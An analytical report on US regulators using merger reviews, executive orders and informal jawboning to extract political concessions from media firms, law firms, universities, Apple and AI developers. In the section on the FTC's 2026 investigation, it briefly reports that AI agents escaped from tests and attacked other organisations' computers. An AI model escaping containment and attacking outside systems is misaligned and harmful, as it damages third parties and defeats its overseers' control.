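Skydance, a film company, paid $8 billion for Paramount, which owns the CBS television network. In the FCC's *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of Paramount Global* (2025), the majority wrote that its approval was "not conditional". But it also made its conclusion "subject to the commitments contained herein". Skydance had sent those commitments to the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, two days earlier.

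Skydance promised that the new company would have no DEI programmes, that its programming would reflect views from across the political spectrum and that CBS's reporting would be unbiased. It also agreed to appoint an ombudsman for at least two years to examine complaints of bias at CBS.

In January 2025, Skydance and Paramount told the FCC that any condition about viewpoints would amount to an attack on the First Amendment. That month the Center for American Rights, a law firm that had accused CBS of bias, suggested an ombudsman, and by July Skydance was offering to appoint one.

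The FCC accepted that it could not order some kinds of programming. When unions asked it to make Paramount maintain a minimum amount of work written by their members, it replied that the First Amendment and the Communications Act's ban on censorship prevented this. Accepting a promise is legally different from imposing a condition, but the difference matters less in practice when the agency receiving the promise can also block the deal. The FCC also left open a separate complaint about how CBS had edited an interview with Kamala Harris, so it kept some leverage after approving the deal.

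Trump had sued Paramount over the same interview, and in July the company agreed to pay $16 million towards his future presidential library, according to StreamTV Insider's *FCC greenlights $8B Paramount-Skydance deal*. Commissioner Anna Gomez, a Democrat, dissented from the approval. In *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025), she wrote that the FCC had "used its vast power to pressure Paramount" into settling. She also accused it of imposing "never-before-seen controls" over editorial judgment. The majority called Trump's lawsuit unrelated to its review.

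The documents support Gomez's claims about the newsroom more strongly than her claims about the lawsuit. Skydance made its promises to Carr in writing, and the FCC relied on them in its decision. The timing of the settlement is suspicious, but neither the order nor the dissent identifies a request from an official for Paramount to settle.

### Verizon's letter

The link between promise and approval was closer in Verizon's $20 billion purchase of Frontier, a broadband company. Carr began investigating Verizon's DEI policies in February 2025 and had threatened to block mergers by companies that promoted "invidious forms of DEI discrimination", according to TheWrap's *FCC Approves $20 Billion Verizon-Frontier Communications Merger*. On 15 May Verizon wrote to him that it was "ending its DEI-related policies", quoted in Fierce Network's *Verizon ditches DEI to get its Frontier deal quickly approved*.

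Three FCC bureau chiefs approved the merger the next day, accepting the promise as "firm and definite" in *Frontier Communications Parent, Inc. and Verizon Communications, Inc. Application for Consent* (2025). Gomez called the agency's pressure on companies over DEI "sinister" and said the commissioners should have voted on such a large deal, according to Communications Daily's *Gomez Criticizes FCC Order Approving Verizon/Frontier* (2025).

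Much of the review was ordinary. FCC staff found nearly two million places where both companies offered home broadband, and calculated that about 97% of them had at least one other high-speed provider. They concluded that the merger was unlikely to harm competition.

The FCC was much stricter with requests from others. Intrado, which provides emergency-call services, wanted Verizon to check the effect on 911 calls before retiring old circuits. A union wanted Verizon to hire more of its own staff and use fewer subcontractors. The FCC turned both down because the problems had existed before the merger, although Verizon's DEI policies had too. The bureau chiefs wrote that Verizon's commitment to equal opportunity would strengthen investment and service quality, but did not explain how.

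Verizon also promised to apply its new policies to Frontier, which follows from the merger, but the changes at Verizon itself do not. Those changes also caused Verizon some trouble in California, where the utilities regulator examined the letter in its own review. Verizon testified in that review that its promises complied with state law, including the rules on supplier diversity.

### Advertising and political views

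The Omnicom order has a firmer basis in competition law. Omnicom and Interpublic were the third- and fourth-largest buyers of advertising space in the United States, according to the FTC's June 2025 announcement of the proposed settlement. The FTC alleged that advertising agencies had coordinated, partly through industry associations, to keep advertisements off certain websites.

An advertiser whose agency refuses to place ads on a news site can hire another agency, unless all the large agencies have agreed to refuse. Such an agreement is easier to arrange when there are fewer agencies. *The FTC's DEI for Conservatives*, from the think tank American Action Forum, sets out this theory but criticises the FTC's political use of it. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, defended the order on competition grounds, as a remedy for the greater concentration the merger would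 cause.

The final order, issued in September, covers more than agreements between agencies. The FTC said it had removed Omnicom's ability to withhold advertising from publishers because of their political views, unless a client specifically asked it to. The restriction includes views on "the veracity of news reporting", according to MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions*. An agency that kept ads off a site because it thought the site's reporting was false could therefore have to show that the client had asked it to do so.

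*File No. 251 004, Omnicom/IPG* (2025), a comment from the consumer-advocacy group Public Knowledge, argued that the proposed order violated the First Amendment and ignored the merger's real threats to competition. Commissioners voted 2–0 for the order, and a third, Mark Meador, took no part. All three were Republicans because Trump had dismissed the two Democrats, as Axios' *FTC approves Omnicom, IPG merger but says they can't coordinate* (2025) noted.

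Of the three deals, Omnicom's comes closest to removing a use restriction. Omnicom can no longer apply its own policy on where advertisements appear, but its clients can still choose where theirs appear. An "any lawful use" clause similarly replaces the vendor's judgement with the customer's.

The FTC could try to apply the same theory to AI developers if several of them agreed to refuse surveillance work. It might call the agreement a group boycott, even if the developers had good reasons for it. The theory would not fit a company that decided alone to keep a restriction, as Anthropic did.

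### Were the regulators doing their job?

There is a reasonable case that merger approvals, licences and antitrust have been used to win political concessions. The FCC's public-interest test is broad, and the agency has accepted voluntary promises in many earlier mergers. In its decision approving Skydance's merger with Paramount, it cited its 2011 approval of Comcast's merger with NBC Universal, which included a mechanism to prevent editorial bias. It also found that Skydance owned no television stations, so the deal would not combine any. Commissioner Olivia Trusty described the result as the "free market at work", according to TheWrap's *Read FCC Commissioner Anna M. Gomez's Scathing Dissent After Skydance-Paramount Approval*.

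Some DEI practices may also be unlawful discrimination, and a regulator may properly want a company to obey the law. Companies sometimes want to change such policies anyway, and then a merger affects only when they do it.

Carr's statements make this reading hard to accept for the FCC deals. He had said in advance that he would use merger approvals against DEI. When the Paramount deal went through, he said Americans no longer trusted the national news media and it was "time for a change", according to an FCC (2025) press release. On Fox News that day, he called the cancellation of Stephen Colbert's CBS show one of the "consequences" of Trump's campaign against established broadcasters, according to Communications Daily's *Gomez Full FCC Should Decide on Skydance/Paramount* (2025).

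The FCC used its approvals to win political concessions. The FTC's motives are harder to judge. Preventing coordinated boycotts is ordinary competition work, but the FTC singled out boycotts over political views and also restricted decisions Omnicom makes on its own.

### Regulators and AI developers

The FTC first looked closely at AI developers' finances under Joe Biden. In January 2024 it ordered Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to provide information about their investments and partnerships. Its chair, Lina Khan, wanted to know whether large companies were gaining undue influence or privileged access (O'Brien 2024, *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*). These are ordinary competition questions, unrelated to what a developer lets customers do with its models.

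On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. The investigation had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations' computers. This investigation is separate from the earlier one into partnerships, and the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation, according to Keith (2026) in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

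Two weeks later the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. It asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It also asked for marketing materials and planned to question the companies' top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

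Neither account suggests that the FTC wanted a company to drop a use restriction. The agency is asking whether safeguards were too weak. A consumer-protection case could even help keep a restriction in place, because a company that advertises a ban and then quietly lifts it may be deceiving its customers. The investigation also covers OpenAI, which had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, so it does not look like a punishment for refusing the Pentagon's terms.

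The FTC investigation could still become a source of pressure. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House's AI task force, and the investigation is broad enough to give officials many opportunities to raise other subjects. An executive negotiating with the Pentagon might hope that a concession to it would help with the FTC, even if nobody had suggested this.

Antitrust lawsuits could have a similar effect on larger companies. The Justice Department sued Google over internet search in 2020, and the FTC sued Amazon over its online store in 2023. Both companies also sell AI, but the government brought these cases years before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and neither complaint was about how a model may be used. A political bargain would be easiest to strike in settlement talks. A judge would have to review the settlement in a Justice Department case, which would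 make an unrelated term harder to hide.

None of the investigations and lawsuits described here openly sought the removal of a use restriction. This doesn't rule out a private request, because merger filings are confidential and officials can raise the subject by phone.

Suppose a cloud company wants to buy an AI developer that forbids the use of its models for mass surveillance. The FTC examines the deal for eight months, the developer drops its ban, and the FTC clears the deal the next day. The timing would be suspicious, but the developer might have made the change to win a defence contract. An email, a draft condition or sworn testimony showing that an official reviewing the merger had raised the ban would be much better evidence of pressure. It would also help to know whether the FTC had cleared a similar deal faster when the developer had no such ban.

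A regulator may also have a legitimate reason to object to a use restriction. Some AI vendors forbid customers to use a model's answers to build a competing model, and a merger could make that rule more harmful to rivals. A ban on using a model for mass surveillance seems much less likely to reduce competition, so a demand to remove one during a merger review would need another explanation.

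## Did the 2025 orders against law firms and universities set the pattern?

In the year before its dispute with Anthropic, the Trump administration used similar methods against large law firms and universities. It accused them publicly, imposed or threatened several penalties at once, and eased off on those that made deals. The four law firms that sued all won their first rulings, and Harvard won the main case over its funding. No public document shows that officials used these cases as a model for Anthropic. The Anthropic dispute also differed from the earlier ones because it was about how a customer could use a company's product.

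### What the law-firm orders did

On 6 March 2025 Trump signed an executive order called "Addressing Risks from Perkins Coie LLP". He signed orders with matching titles against Paul Weiss on 14 March, Jenner & Block on 25 March and WilmerHale on 27 March, according to a court brief by the New York City Bar Association (2026). An order against Susman Godfrey followed in April.

CBS News' *Justice Department moves to drop defense of Trump's executive orders* reports that each firm had employed someone Trump disliked or represented a client he opposed. Perkins Coie had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. WilmerHale had employed Robert Mueller, and Jenner & Block had employed Andrew Weissmann. Both men investigated Russian interference in that year's election, and both had left the firms years before the orders. Susman Godfrey represented Dominion Voting Systems when it sued Fox News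 over false claims about the 2020 election.

Trump ordered agencies to suspend the security clearances of the firms' lawyers, end federal contracts and keep the firms' staff out of federal buildings, according to Associated Press' *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump’s sanctions against them* (2026). These measures could stop lawyers from doing ordinary work, such as reading classified evidence in a client's case, which requires a clearance, or meeting in a federal building with the regulator investigating a client.

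The orders also put pressure on the firms' clients. Government contractors had to disclose whether they had hired one of the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. Clients risked losing their government contracts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Seek to Extend Win Streak in DC Appeal*. An aircraft-parts maker that used Perkins Coie for a patent dispute would have had to tell the government, and changing lawyers would have been the safest way to protect its contracts. Several firms told the courts that the orders would effectively bankrupt them.

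### Nine firms settled and four sued

Paul Weiss made a deal within a week. It promised $40 million of free legal work for causes the White House supported, and Trump revoked the order on 21 March. Eight other firms then made deals to avoid getting an order of their own:

- Skadden, Willkie Farr, Milbank and Cadwalader each promised $100 million of free work.
- Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Simpson Thacher and A&O Shearman each promised $125 million.

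The firms' commitments total $940 million, consistent with the White House's count of nearly $1 billion. Both figures are the value of lawyers' time, not cash paid to the government. Firms also agreed to change or scrap diversity programmes and to hire lawyers from across the political spectrum, according to Best Law Firms' *Trump Administration Hopes to Revive Executive Orders Targeting Law Firms*.

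Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued instead. In May and June 2025, four judges in Washington, two of them appointed by George W. Bush, ruled the orders unconstitutional and permanently blocked them. Techdirt's *Judge To Trump* (2025) reported that at an early hearing in the Perkins Coie case, Judge Beryl Howell compared the president's approach to the Queen of Hearts shouting "Off with their heads!" in *Alice in Wonderland*.

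The government appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the court that later heard Anthropic's challenge. On 2 March 2026 the Justice Department said it would drop the appeals. It reversed that decision less than 24 hours later, after news articles described the move as a major victory for the firms, according to WHIO's *Appeals court to hear arguments over Trump's orders*. The court let the appeals continue and heard them on 14 May.

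The government argued that the lower courts had intruded on the president's power to deal with racial discrimination and security risks at law firms. Its lawyer also said no court may review a president's decision to revoke a security clearance, even if he revoked it because the holder refused to pay a $1 million bribe, according to a summary in Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*.

This argument matters to AI developers too, because a company needs a clearance to support classified projects. If the judges accept it and later courts extend it from individual lawyers to companies, the Pentagon could withdraw a developer's clearance over limits on the use of a model without having to defend its reasons.

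The D.C. Circuit had not ruled by 19 November. Paul Clement, who argued the appeal for all four firms, said that day he could imagine the administration appealing to the Supreme Court, particularly if the judges were divided (Simson 2026, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*).

### Columbia paid and Harvard sued

In March 2025 the administration cancelled about $400 million in grants and contracts with Columbia University, which it accused of failing to protect Jewish students from harassment. Two weeks later Columbia agreed to many of the government's demands, but the government did not restore most of the money. In a July settlement, the university agreed to pay $200 million over three years, plus $21 million to resolve claims of discrimination against Jewish employees, and to accept an outside monitor. The government agreed to restore most of the cancelled grants.

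Other universities also made deals. *Tracking the Trump administration’s deals with colleges* (Unglesbee, Spitalniak and Schwartz, 2025) lists the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill as the seventh college to settle.

In April 2025 a federal antisemitism task force sent Harvard a letter demanding sweeping changes to its handling of protests, its academic programmes and its admissions. After Harvard refused, the government froze more than $2.2 billion in research grants. It also tried to stop the university from enrolling foreign students and threatened its tax-exempt status.

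In September 2025 Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the funding cuts at Harvard were illegal retaliation. She found that the affected research had little connection to discrimination against Jews. Her ruling restored more than $2.6 billion, and payments have started again, according to KSAT's *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* (2026). Harvard has recovered more than Columbia lost, without paying a settlement, but it could lose the money again on appeal.

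The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, heard that appeal on 5 October 2026. By then the government had largely stopped arguing about antisemitism. Its lawyer, Michael Velchik, called the case a dispute over terminated contracts and said "there's no First Amendment right to money" (The Harvard Crimson, *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts*, 2026). On that view, only the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government, could order payment. Clement, who also represents Harvard, replied that the university's retaliation claims did not depend on the contracts.

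The First Circuit had apparently not ruled in Harvard's case by 20 November, when Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) described the state of the law. Four days earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to hear a similar case about grants to University of California researchers. That left in place a Ninth Circuit decision that lets First Amendment claims over cancelled grants go ahead in ordinary district courts, but sends claims based only on a contract to the Court of Federal Claims. The refusal helps Harvard a little, but it does not bind the First Circuit.

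Judge Lin, who later ruled for Anthropic in its California case, had ordered the government to reinstate the University of California grants. According to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*, two agencies had searched applications for words such as "diversity" and "climate change" and cancelled awards that contained them. The Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin that the government had probably punished researchers for their perceived views. It would also hear any appeal in the Anthropic case.

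### Five points of comparison

The table compares Anthropic's treatment with that of the law firms and Harvard, the university that fought its penalties in court.

| | Law firms | Harvard | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public accusation | Orders naming each firm | Antisemitism, liberal bias | Posts by Trump and Hegseth |
| Several levers at once | Clearances, buildings, contracts | Grants, foreign students, tax status | Agency ban, designations, contractor ban |
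| Pressure through third parties | Clients with federal contracts | Little | Defence contractors |
| Offer to settle | Free legal work | Demands before the cuts | Deadline, then more talks |
| Reasons written afterwards | No | Partly | Mostly |

Politicians often attack companies and universities, so the public accusations alone are weak evidence of a pattern. Judges did, however, use them as evidence of motive. Trump put his accusations against the law firms in the orders themselves, and he and Hegseth later did the same with Anthropic.

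The universities, the law firms and Anthropic all faced penalties that had little to do with the original complaint. Universities faced cuts to medical research funding over their handling of protests, and a law firm faced limits on its staff's access to federal buildings over its work for a voting-machine company. The Treasury and the State Department stopped using Claude because of a dispute over military contracts.

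The cases of the law firms and Anthropic were most alike in how the government pressured their customers. A firm's clients had to tell the government about the relationship, which gave them a reason to end it quietly. Hegseth went further by banning all commercial activity between military contractors and Anthropic. Harvard's case is less similar because the government withheld money that it paid to the university directly. In its measures against foreign students, the government hurt people outside the dispute but did not ask anyone to stop dealing with Harvard.

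The offers to settle came at different times. Harvard and Anthropic received demands first and were punished after refusing them, whereas Trump punished Perkins Coie for work it had already done. The offers also cast doubt on the stated reasons for the penalties. If Paul Weiss was a risk to the country on 14 March 2025, a promise of free legal work a few days later would not have removed that risk. WilmerHale and Jenner & Block both cited the Paul Weiss deal in their appeal briefs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Fight DOJ Bid to Revive Orders* (2026).

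Michael's talks with Amodei after the designation create a similar problem for the Pentagon, but they are easier to defend than the Paul Weiss deal because a new contract could at least have settled the dispute over permitted uses.

The clearest evidence that the government wrote its reasons after acting comes from Anthropic's own case, where Michael's risk memorandum followed two of the three measures that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed. Judge Sandra Lynch made a similar complaint at the Harvard hearing. "There was no investigation," she said. "There was simply an announcement." Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* also reports that this was the first hearing at which the government made jurisdiction its main argument.

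The law firms do not fit this point, because Trump gave his reasons in the orders when he signed them. The firms objected that those reasons were unconstitutional.

### The Pentagon was a customer

The comparison fails because the disputes were about different things. Anthropic was supplying a product to the Pentagon and would not accept a term about how the Pentagon could use it. A buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms has an ordinary reason to go elsewhere. Perkins Coie's work for Hillary Clinton, however, was not a service to the government, and the demands on Harvard went well beyond the research its grants paid for.

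This difference probably affected the results. All four judges in the law-firm cases found the orders unconstitutional, while the two courts that ruled on Anthropic disagreed with each other. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on the refused contract term, and the law firms' cases involved nothing comparable.

The government is now trying to frame Harvard's case in a similar way, as a contract dispute. But that argument would be less useful against Anthropic. Velchik's main objection was that a district judge had ordered the government to keep paying, and Lin's orders do not require the Pentagon to buy anything from the company.

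The law-firm cases are a good comparison for Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors' private dealings, because neither was needed to settle the Pentagon's own contract. They are a weaker comparison for the supply-chain designations, which at least concerned products the military would use.

WilmerHale, which Trump targeted in March 2025, represents Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and its brief cites the ruling in favour of Jenner & Block. If the order against WilmerHale had stayed in force, its lawyers would have been fighting a national-security case with their clearances suspended and their access to federal buildings restricted. The firm took the case, which suggests the order did not scare it away from clients in conflict with the administration, but one case cannot show whether other firms became more cautious.

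### Did settling buy lasting peace?

Settling seems to have given the law firms at least a truce. Trump lifted the order against Paul Weiss, and accounts of the May 2026 hearing mention no later order against any of the nine firms that made deals. Besides having to do free work, settling firms lost many prominent lawyers, who called the deals a surrender to unlawful intimidation.

The four firms that sued have also avoided the penalties since they won, though they have paid for long litigation and still face the appeal. Settling therefore did not clearly protect firms better than suing did. But the settling firms may have relied more on work that needs the government's goodwill, such as merger approvals, so a long fight could have hurt them more even if they won.

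Columbia's first concessions, in March 2025, did not restore most of its federal funding, and four months later it had to agree to pay $221 million. A target that concedes without getting a written promise in return may only show that it is willing to concede more.

Harvard's court victories protected its money but have not ended its conflict with the government either. The university has faced new demands on its time and lawyers. The administration brought a separate lawsuit accusing Harvard of failing to protect Jewish students, which a judge dismissed in August 2026 (Williams 2026, *Harvard wins dismissal of Trump administration lawsuit over alleged harassment*). In October the administration opened an investigation into alleged fraud in Harvard's use of visas for visiting students and researchers (Harvard Magazine, *Judge Vacates Trump Administration Limit on International Student Visas*).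 It announced the investigation after a hearing in the case over Harvard's right to host foreign students.

A settlement may also fail to bind the next administration. Judge Gustavo Gelpí pointed out at the October hearing that Harvard had settled two federal civil-rights cases under the previous administration and was taking steps to comply. The Trump administration still cut Harvard's funding over antisemitism.

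On 17 November a judge in Washington ordered the White House to produce communications and other records about the 2025 orders against law firms and the agreements that followed (Knezevich (2026), in *White House Ordered To Provide Docs On BigLaw Deals*). Those records may soon show whether officials promised the firms lasting protection or only agreed not to punish them for the time being.

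## What has political pressure achieved without a formal order?

Officials can sometimes change what a company does without issuing an order. In October 2025, Apple removed several apps for reporting on immigration agents, on the same day the US attorney general said she had demanded the removal of one of them. Government pressure probably explains those removals. Between 2024 and 2025, AI developers loosened some of their own rules, including bans on military work, before any official had publicly asked them to. Developers began loosening the military bans while Joe Biden was president, and government pressure explains much less of that change.

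### When does persuasion become coercion?

Officials who informally pressure a company are jawboning. They may criticise the company and ask it to behave differently, but they may not threaten it. For example, a mayor can tell a bookshop that a novel is offensive and ask it to stop selling the book, but she violates the First Amendment if she adds that fire inspectors will visit every week until it does.

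The Supreme Court drew this line in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. The commission could not punish anyone itself, but the Court ruled against it because a distributor had reasonably understood its notices as threats. In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Court noted that the *Bantam Books* decision had considered the commission's authority, what it wrote and how the distributor reacted.

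In *Vullo*, the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, accused New York's former financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of pressing insurers to drop it because of its views. According to the NRA, she told the insurance market Lloyd's of London that she would go easy on unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) points out that the Court assumed the allegations were true, so it did not decide whether Vullo had made the threat.

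Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion spoke approvingly of four factors that the appeals court had used, according to Bloomberg Law's *NRA Ruling Doesn’t Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship*:

- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official has regulatory authority
- whether the company saw the message as a threat
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences, which the appeals court considered perhaps the most important factor

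According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), judges can also consider other circumstances, and the line between persuasion and coercion is not always clear. The ABA Journal reported that Justice Sotomayor wrote that people are less likely to feel free to ignore an official who has greater and more direct authority over them.

A plaintiff who wins such a case may get only a court order against future pressure, not damages. Officials have qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless earlier cases clearly established that their conduct was illegal. The appeals court granted Vullo this immunity in 2025, after the Supreme Court sent the case back.

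### Who can sue?

A month after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court made it harder for outsiders to bring these cases. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social-media users accused Biden administration officials of pushing platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court held that they lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and had often started before officials contacted them, so the plaintiffs could not show that a particular official had caused a particular removal.

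To get an injunction, plaintiffs must also show a substantial risk that the same officials will harm them again. This is difficult if the officials made their demand once and the company complied.

A company that officials threaten directly can prove its case more easily, because it knows what they said and why it gave way. But companies that give way seldom want to sue, as with export licences and mergers. Outsiders are the most likely to object, and they have to prove what happened in a conversation they did not hear.

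### The removal of the immigration apps

ICEBlock let iPhone users anonymously mark on a map where they saw agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). It had been in Apple's App Store since April 2025 and had more than 1.1 million users, according to *Apple pulled the ICEBlock app, now its creator is suing the government* (Thubron). Officials began attacking the app that summer, after CNN covered it. In July, Attorney General Pam Bondi told Fox News that its developer, Joshua Aaron, "better watch out, because that's not protected speech" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2025).

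On 24 September a gunman fired on an ICE office in Dallas and killed two detainees. The FBI said he had searched for tracking apps, including ICEBlock. On 2 October, Bondi announced that officials had contacted Apple "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app from their App Store — and Apple did so", according to Aaron's *Amended Complaint* (2026).

Apple removed at least two other apps at about the same time, Red Dot and Eyes Up. Eyes Up is for sharing videos of ICE operations. *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store* (Tsai, 2025) quotes Apple as saying it had acted on "information we've received from law enforcement about the safety risks". On 14 October, Bondi and Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, credited the Justice Department with getting a Facebook group removed that reported ICE sightings around Chicago.

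The four factors mostly point towards coercion. "Demanding" is a strong word, and Bondi's department could prosecute people and was already suing Apple for alleged monopoly. She had also publicly warned Aaron that he was under scrutiny. But neither she nor Noem is known to have told Apple what would happen if it refused, and Apple has never said that it felt threatened. Its silence is weak evidence that it didn't, because a company that feared the government would have good reason not to say so.

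On 17 April 2026, Jorge Alonso, a federal judge in Chicago, ruled that Kassandra Rosado, who created the Facebook group, and Mark Hodges, who created Eyes Up, would probably win their case over the pressure. Noem had written in a post that platforms "must be PROACTIVE in stopping the doxxing" of agents, and promised to prosecute people who doxxed them. Alonso called such statements "intimations of a threat", even if they did not directly threaten Apple or Facebook with prosecution, according to *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog.

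The companies' earlier behaviour helped the plaintiffs' case for standing. Before the removals, Facebook had deleted only five of the thousands of posts and comments in Rosado's group, according to the lawsuit. La Nación's *Revés para Trump* reports that Apple had approved Eyes Up in August 2025 without raising the content rule it later cited against the app. In *Murthy*, by contrast, many platforms had been removing similar posts before officials intervened.

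### Did Apple have its own reasons?

In the *Defendants' Reply in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed in Aaron's separate lawsuit in Washington, the government argues that officials gave Apple new information about a danger to agents and that Apple then applied its own rules. It says Aaron has not identified any threat to Apple or any contact between officials and the company since October 2025. It also argues that a demand alone is not enough under *Vullo*, in which the regulator had allegedly threatened specific consequences.

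Apple's history gives this argument some support. In 2019 it removed an app that protesters in Hong Kong used to track police, and it also bars apps that let drivers share the locations of drink-driving checkpoints. Tsai, a software developer, was surprised that ICEBlock had lasted so long. In September 2026 Apple said it had removed ICEBlock because of concerns about agents' safety after the Dallas shooting, including concerns the administration had raised (Sellers, 2026, *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety*).

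The timing supports Aaron. Apple kept ICEBlock in its store for eight days after the shooting, then removed it on the day officials contacted the company. Apple may have had a real concern about safety, but the demand probably determined when it acted, and perhaps whether it acted at all. The safety explanation is weaker for Eyes Up, which remains on Google Play and, according to its creator, does not show agents' locations in real time. But Bondi's announcement named only ICEBlock, so her demand is less directly linked to the removal of Eyes Up.

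Aaron says the threats against him also made him abandon an Android version, change his travel plans and switch to encrypted communications, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*. As of 16 November 2026, the docket showed no ruling on the government's motion to dismiss his case.

In Chicago, the government asked the court on 9 June to dismiss the case (Gibson and Hefter (2026), *Rosado v. Bondi*), but in November it agreed to make Alonso's temporary order permanent. Officials may take "no actions, formal or informal, to demand or pressure" the companies to suppress Eyes Up or Rosado's group, according to Singh in *Free speech nonprofit says US to end efforts to curb Facebook group*. Officials also had to notify Apple and Facebook's owner, Meta, in writing by 20 November.

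The order does not require either company to restore what it removed, and it does not cover ICEBlock. The removals had lasted more than a year by the time the government agreed to the order. Hodges welcomed the agreement but said "it shouldn't take a lawsuit" to make officials respect constitutional rights, according to *VICTORY*, a statement by FIRE, the free-speech group that represented him.

On his first day back in office, Trump condemned the Biden administration for pressing platforms to remove speech. *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy* (Calvert, 2026) argues that if Alonso's order became permanent, Bondi and Noem would have done what Trump condemned. The order has since become permanent. The charge of hypocrisy seems fair, although the government did not admit to coercion in the reported terms of the agreement.

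These cases would help an AI developer less than they helped Rosado and Hodges. *Vullo* protects people from officials who use threats to suppress speech, and a demand that a developer allow its model to be used for surveillance does not obviously do that. As under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, a developer would have a better claim if officials tried to silence it or change its model's answers.

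### The attacks on Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic was already in trouble with the White House before the Pentagon's ultimatum. In September 2025 the news site Semafor reported that the company had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law-enforcement agencies, including the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE, because its usage policy banned domestic surveillance. Two senior officials told Semafor they worried that Anthropic enforced the policy selectively for political reasons and kept its wording vague to allow broad interpretation.

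The complaint about wording was reasonable. "Domestic surveillance" could mean tracking everyone at a protest or reading one suspect's emails under a warrant, and an agency needs to know which a contract allows. But the officials could have asked for a clearer definition without asking Anthropic to drop the ban.

The next month Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay about the dangers of AI by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. Sacks also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation. A week later Amodei published a statement that listed where he agreed with the administration and defended Anthropic's support for a California AI safety law.

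Sacks's post was probably lawful criticism. He did not regulate Anthropic, and his post did not demand a change to its usage policy or mention a penalty. The officials who spoke to Semafor reportedly made no threat either. This pressure may have made Amodei more conciliatory in public, but Anthropic kept its ban on domestic surveillance.

The two episodes are also evidence in the later argument about why the government punished Anthropic. The Semafor report supports the government's claim that officials objected to the restrictions themselves, because it shows officials complaining about the restrictions months before Amodei's public refusal. Sacks, however, was attacking Anthropic's public advocacy.

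### Companies that changed their rules before anyone asked

Companies sometimes change a policy to suit a government before the government demands anything (anticipatory compliance). This is hard to identify, because a company that wants government contracts may make the same change as one that fears punishment. Its managers may also have changed their minds or decided on the new policy long before.

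The kinds of evidence that would reveal pressure in a merger review can also help to separate these explanations:

- **Timing.** A change that a company planned before an election is unlikely to be a response to the winner.
- **Internal documents.** An email in which executives discuss how to avoid an investigation would be strong evidence of fear. A sales forecast for defence contracts would point to commercial interest.
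- **Comparison with other firms.** If companies that do not sell to the government or need its approval made the same change, fear of that government is a weaker explanation.

The table lists the main changes of 2024 and early 2025. Four of the six came before Trump took office on 20 January 2025, although two of those came after he won the election.

| Company | Date | Change | President |
|---|---|---|---|
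| OpenAI | 10 January 2024 | Removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses | Biden |
| Meta | 4 November 2024 | Opened its Llama models to US defence users | Biden, the day before the election |
| Meta | 7 January 2025 | Announced the end of fact-checking by outside groups in the US | Biden, after Trump's win |
| Meta | 10 January 2025 | Ended its main diversity programmes | Biden, after Trump's win |
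| Google | 4 February 2025 | Removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance | Trump |
| Google | 5 February 2025 | Dropped diversity targets for hiring | Trump |

### OpenAI and Meta open the door to the military

OpenAI's old usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new one dropped the military ban but still required users not to harm others or "develop or use weapons". OpenAI said it revised the policy to make its rules clearer. It also said some national-security uses fitted its mission, and cited cybersecurity work it was already doing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

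OpenAI made the change a year before Trump returned to office, so fear of him is not a plausible explanation. Commercial interest is more convincing, because the old wording made it awkward for OpenAI to sell even harmless tools to the military. Its managers may also have believed that helping with cyber defence was right. In December 2024 the company went further and announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, to improve defences against drones.

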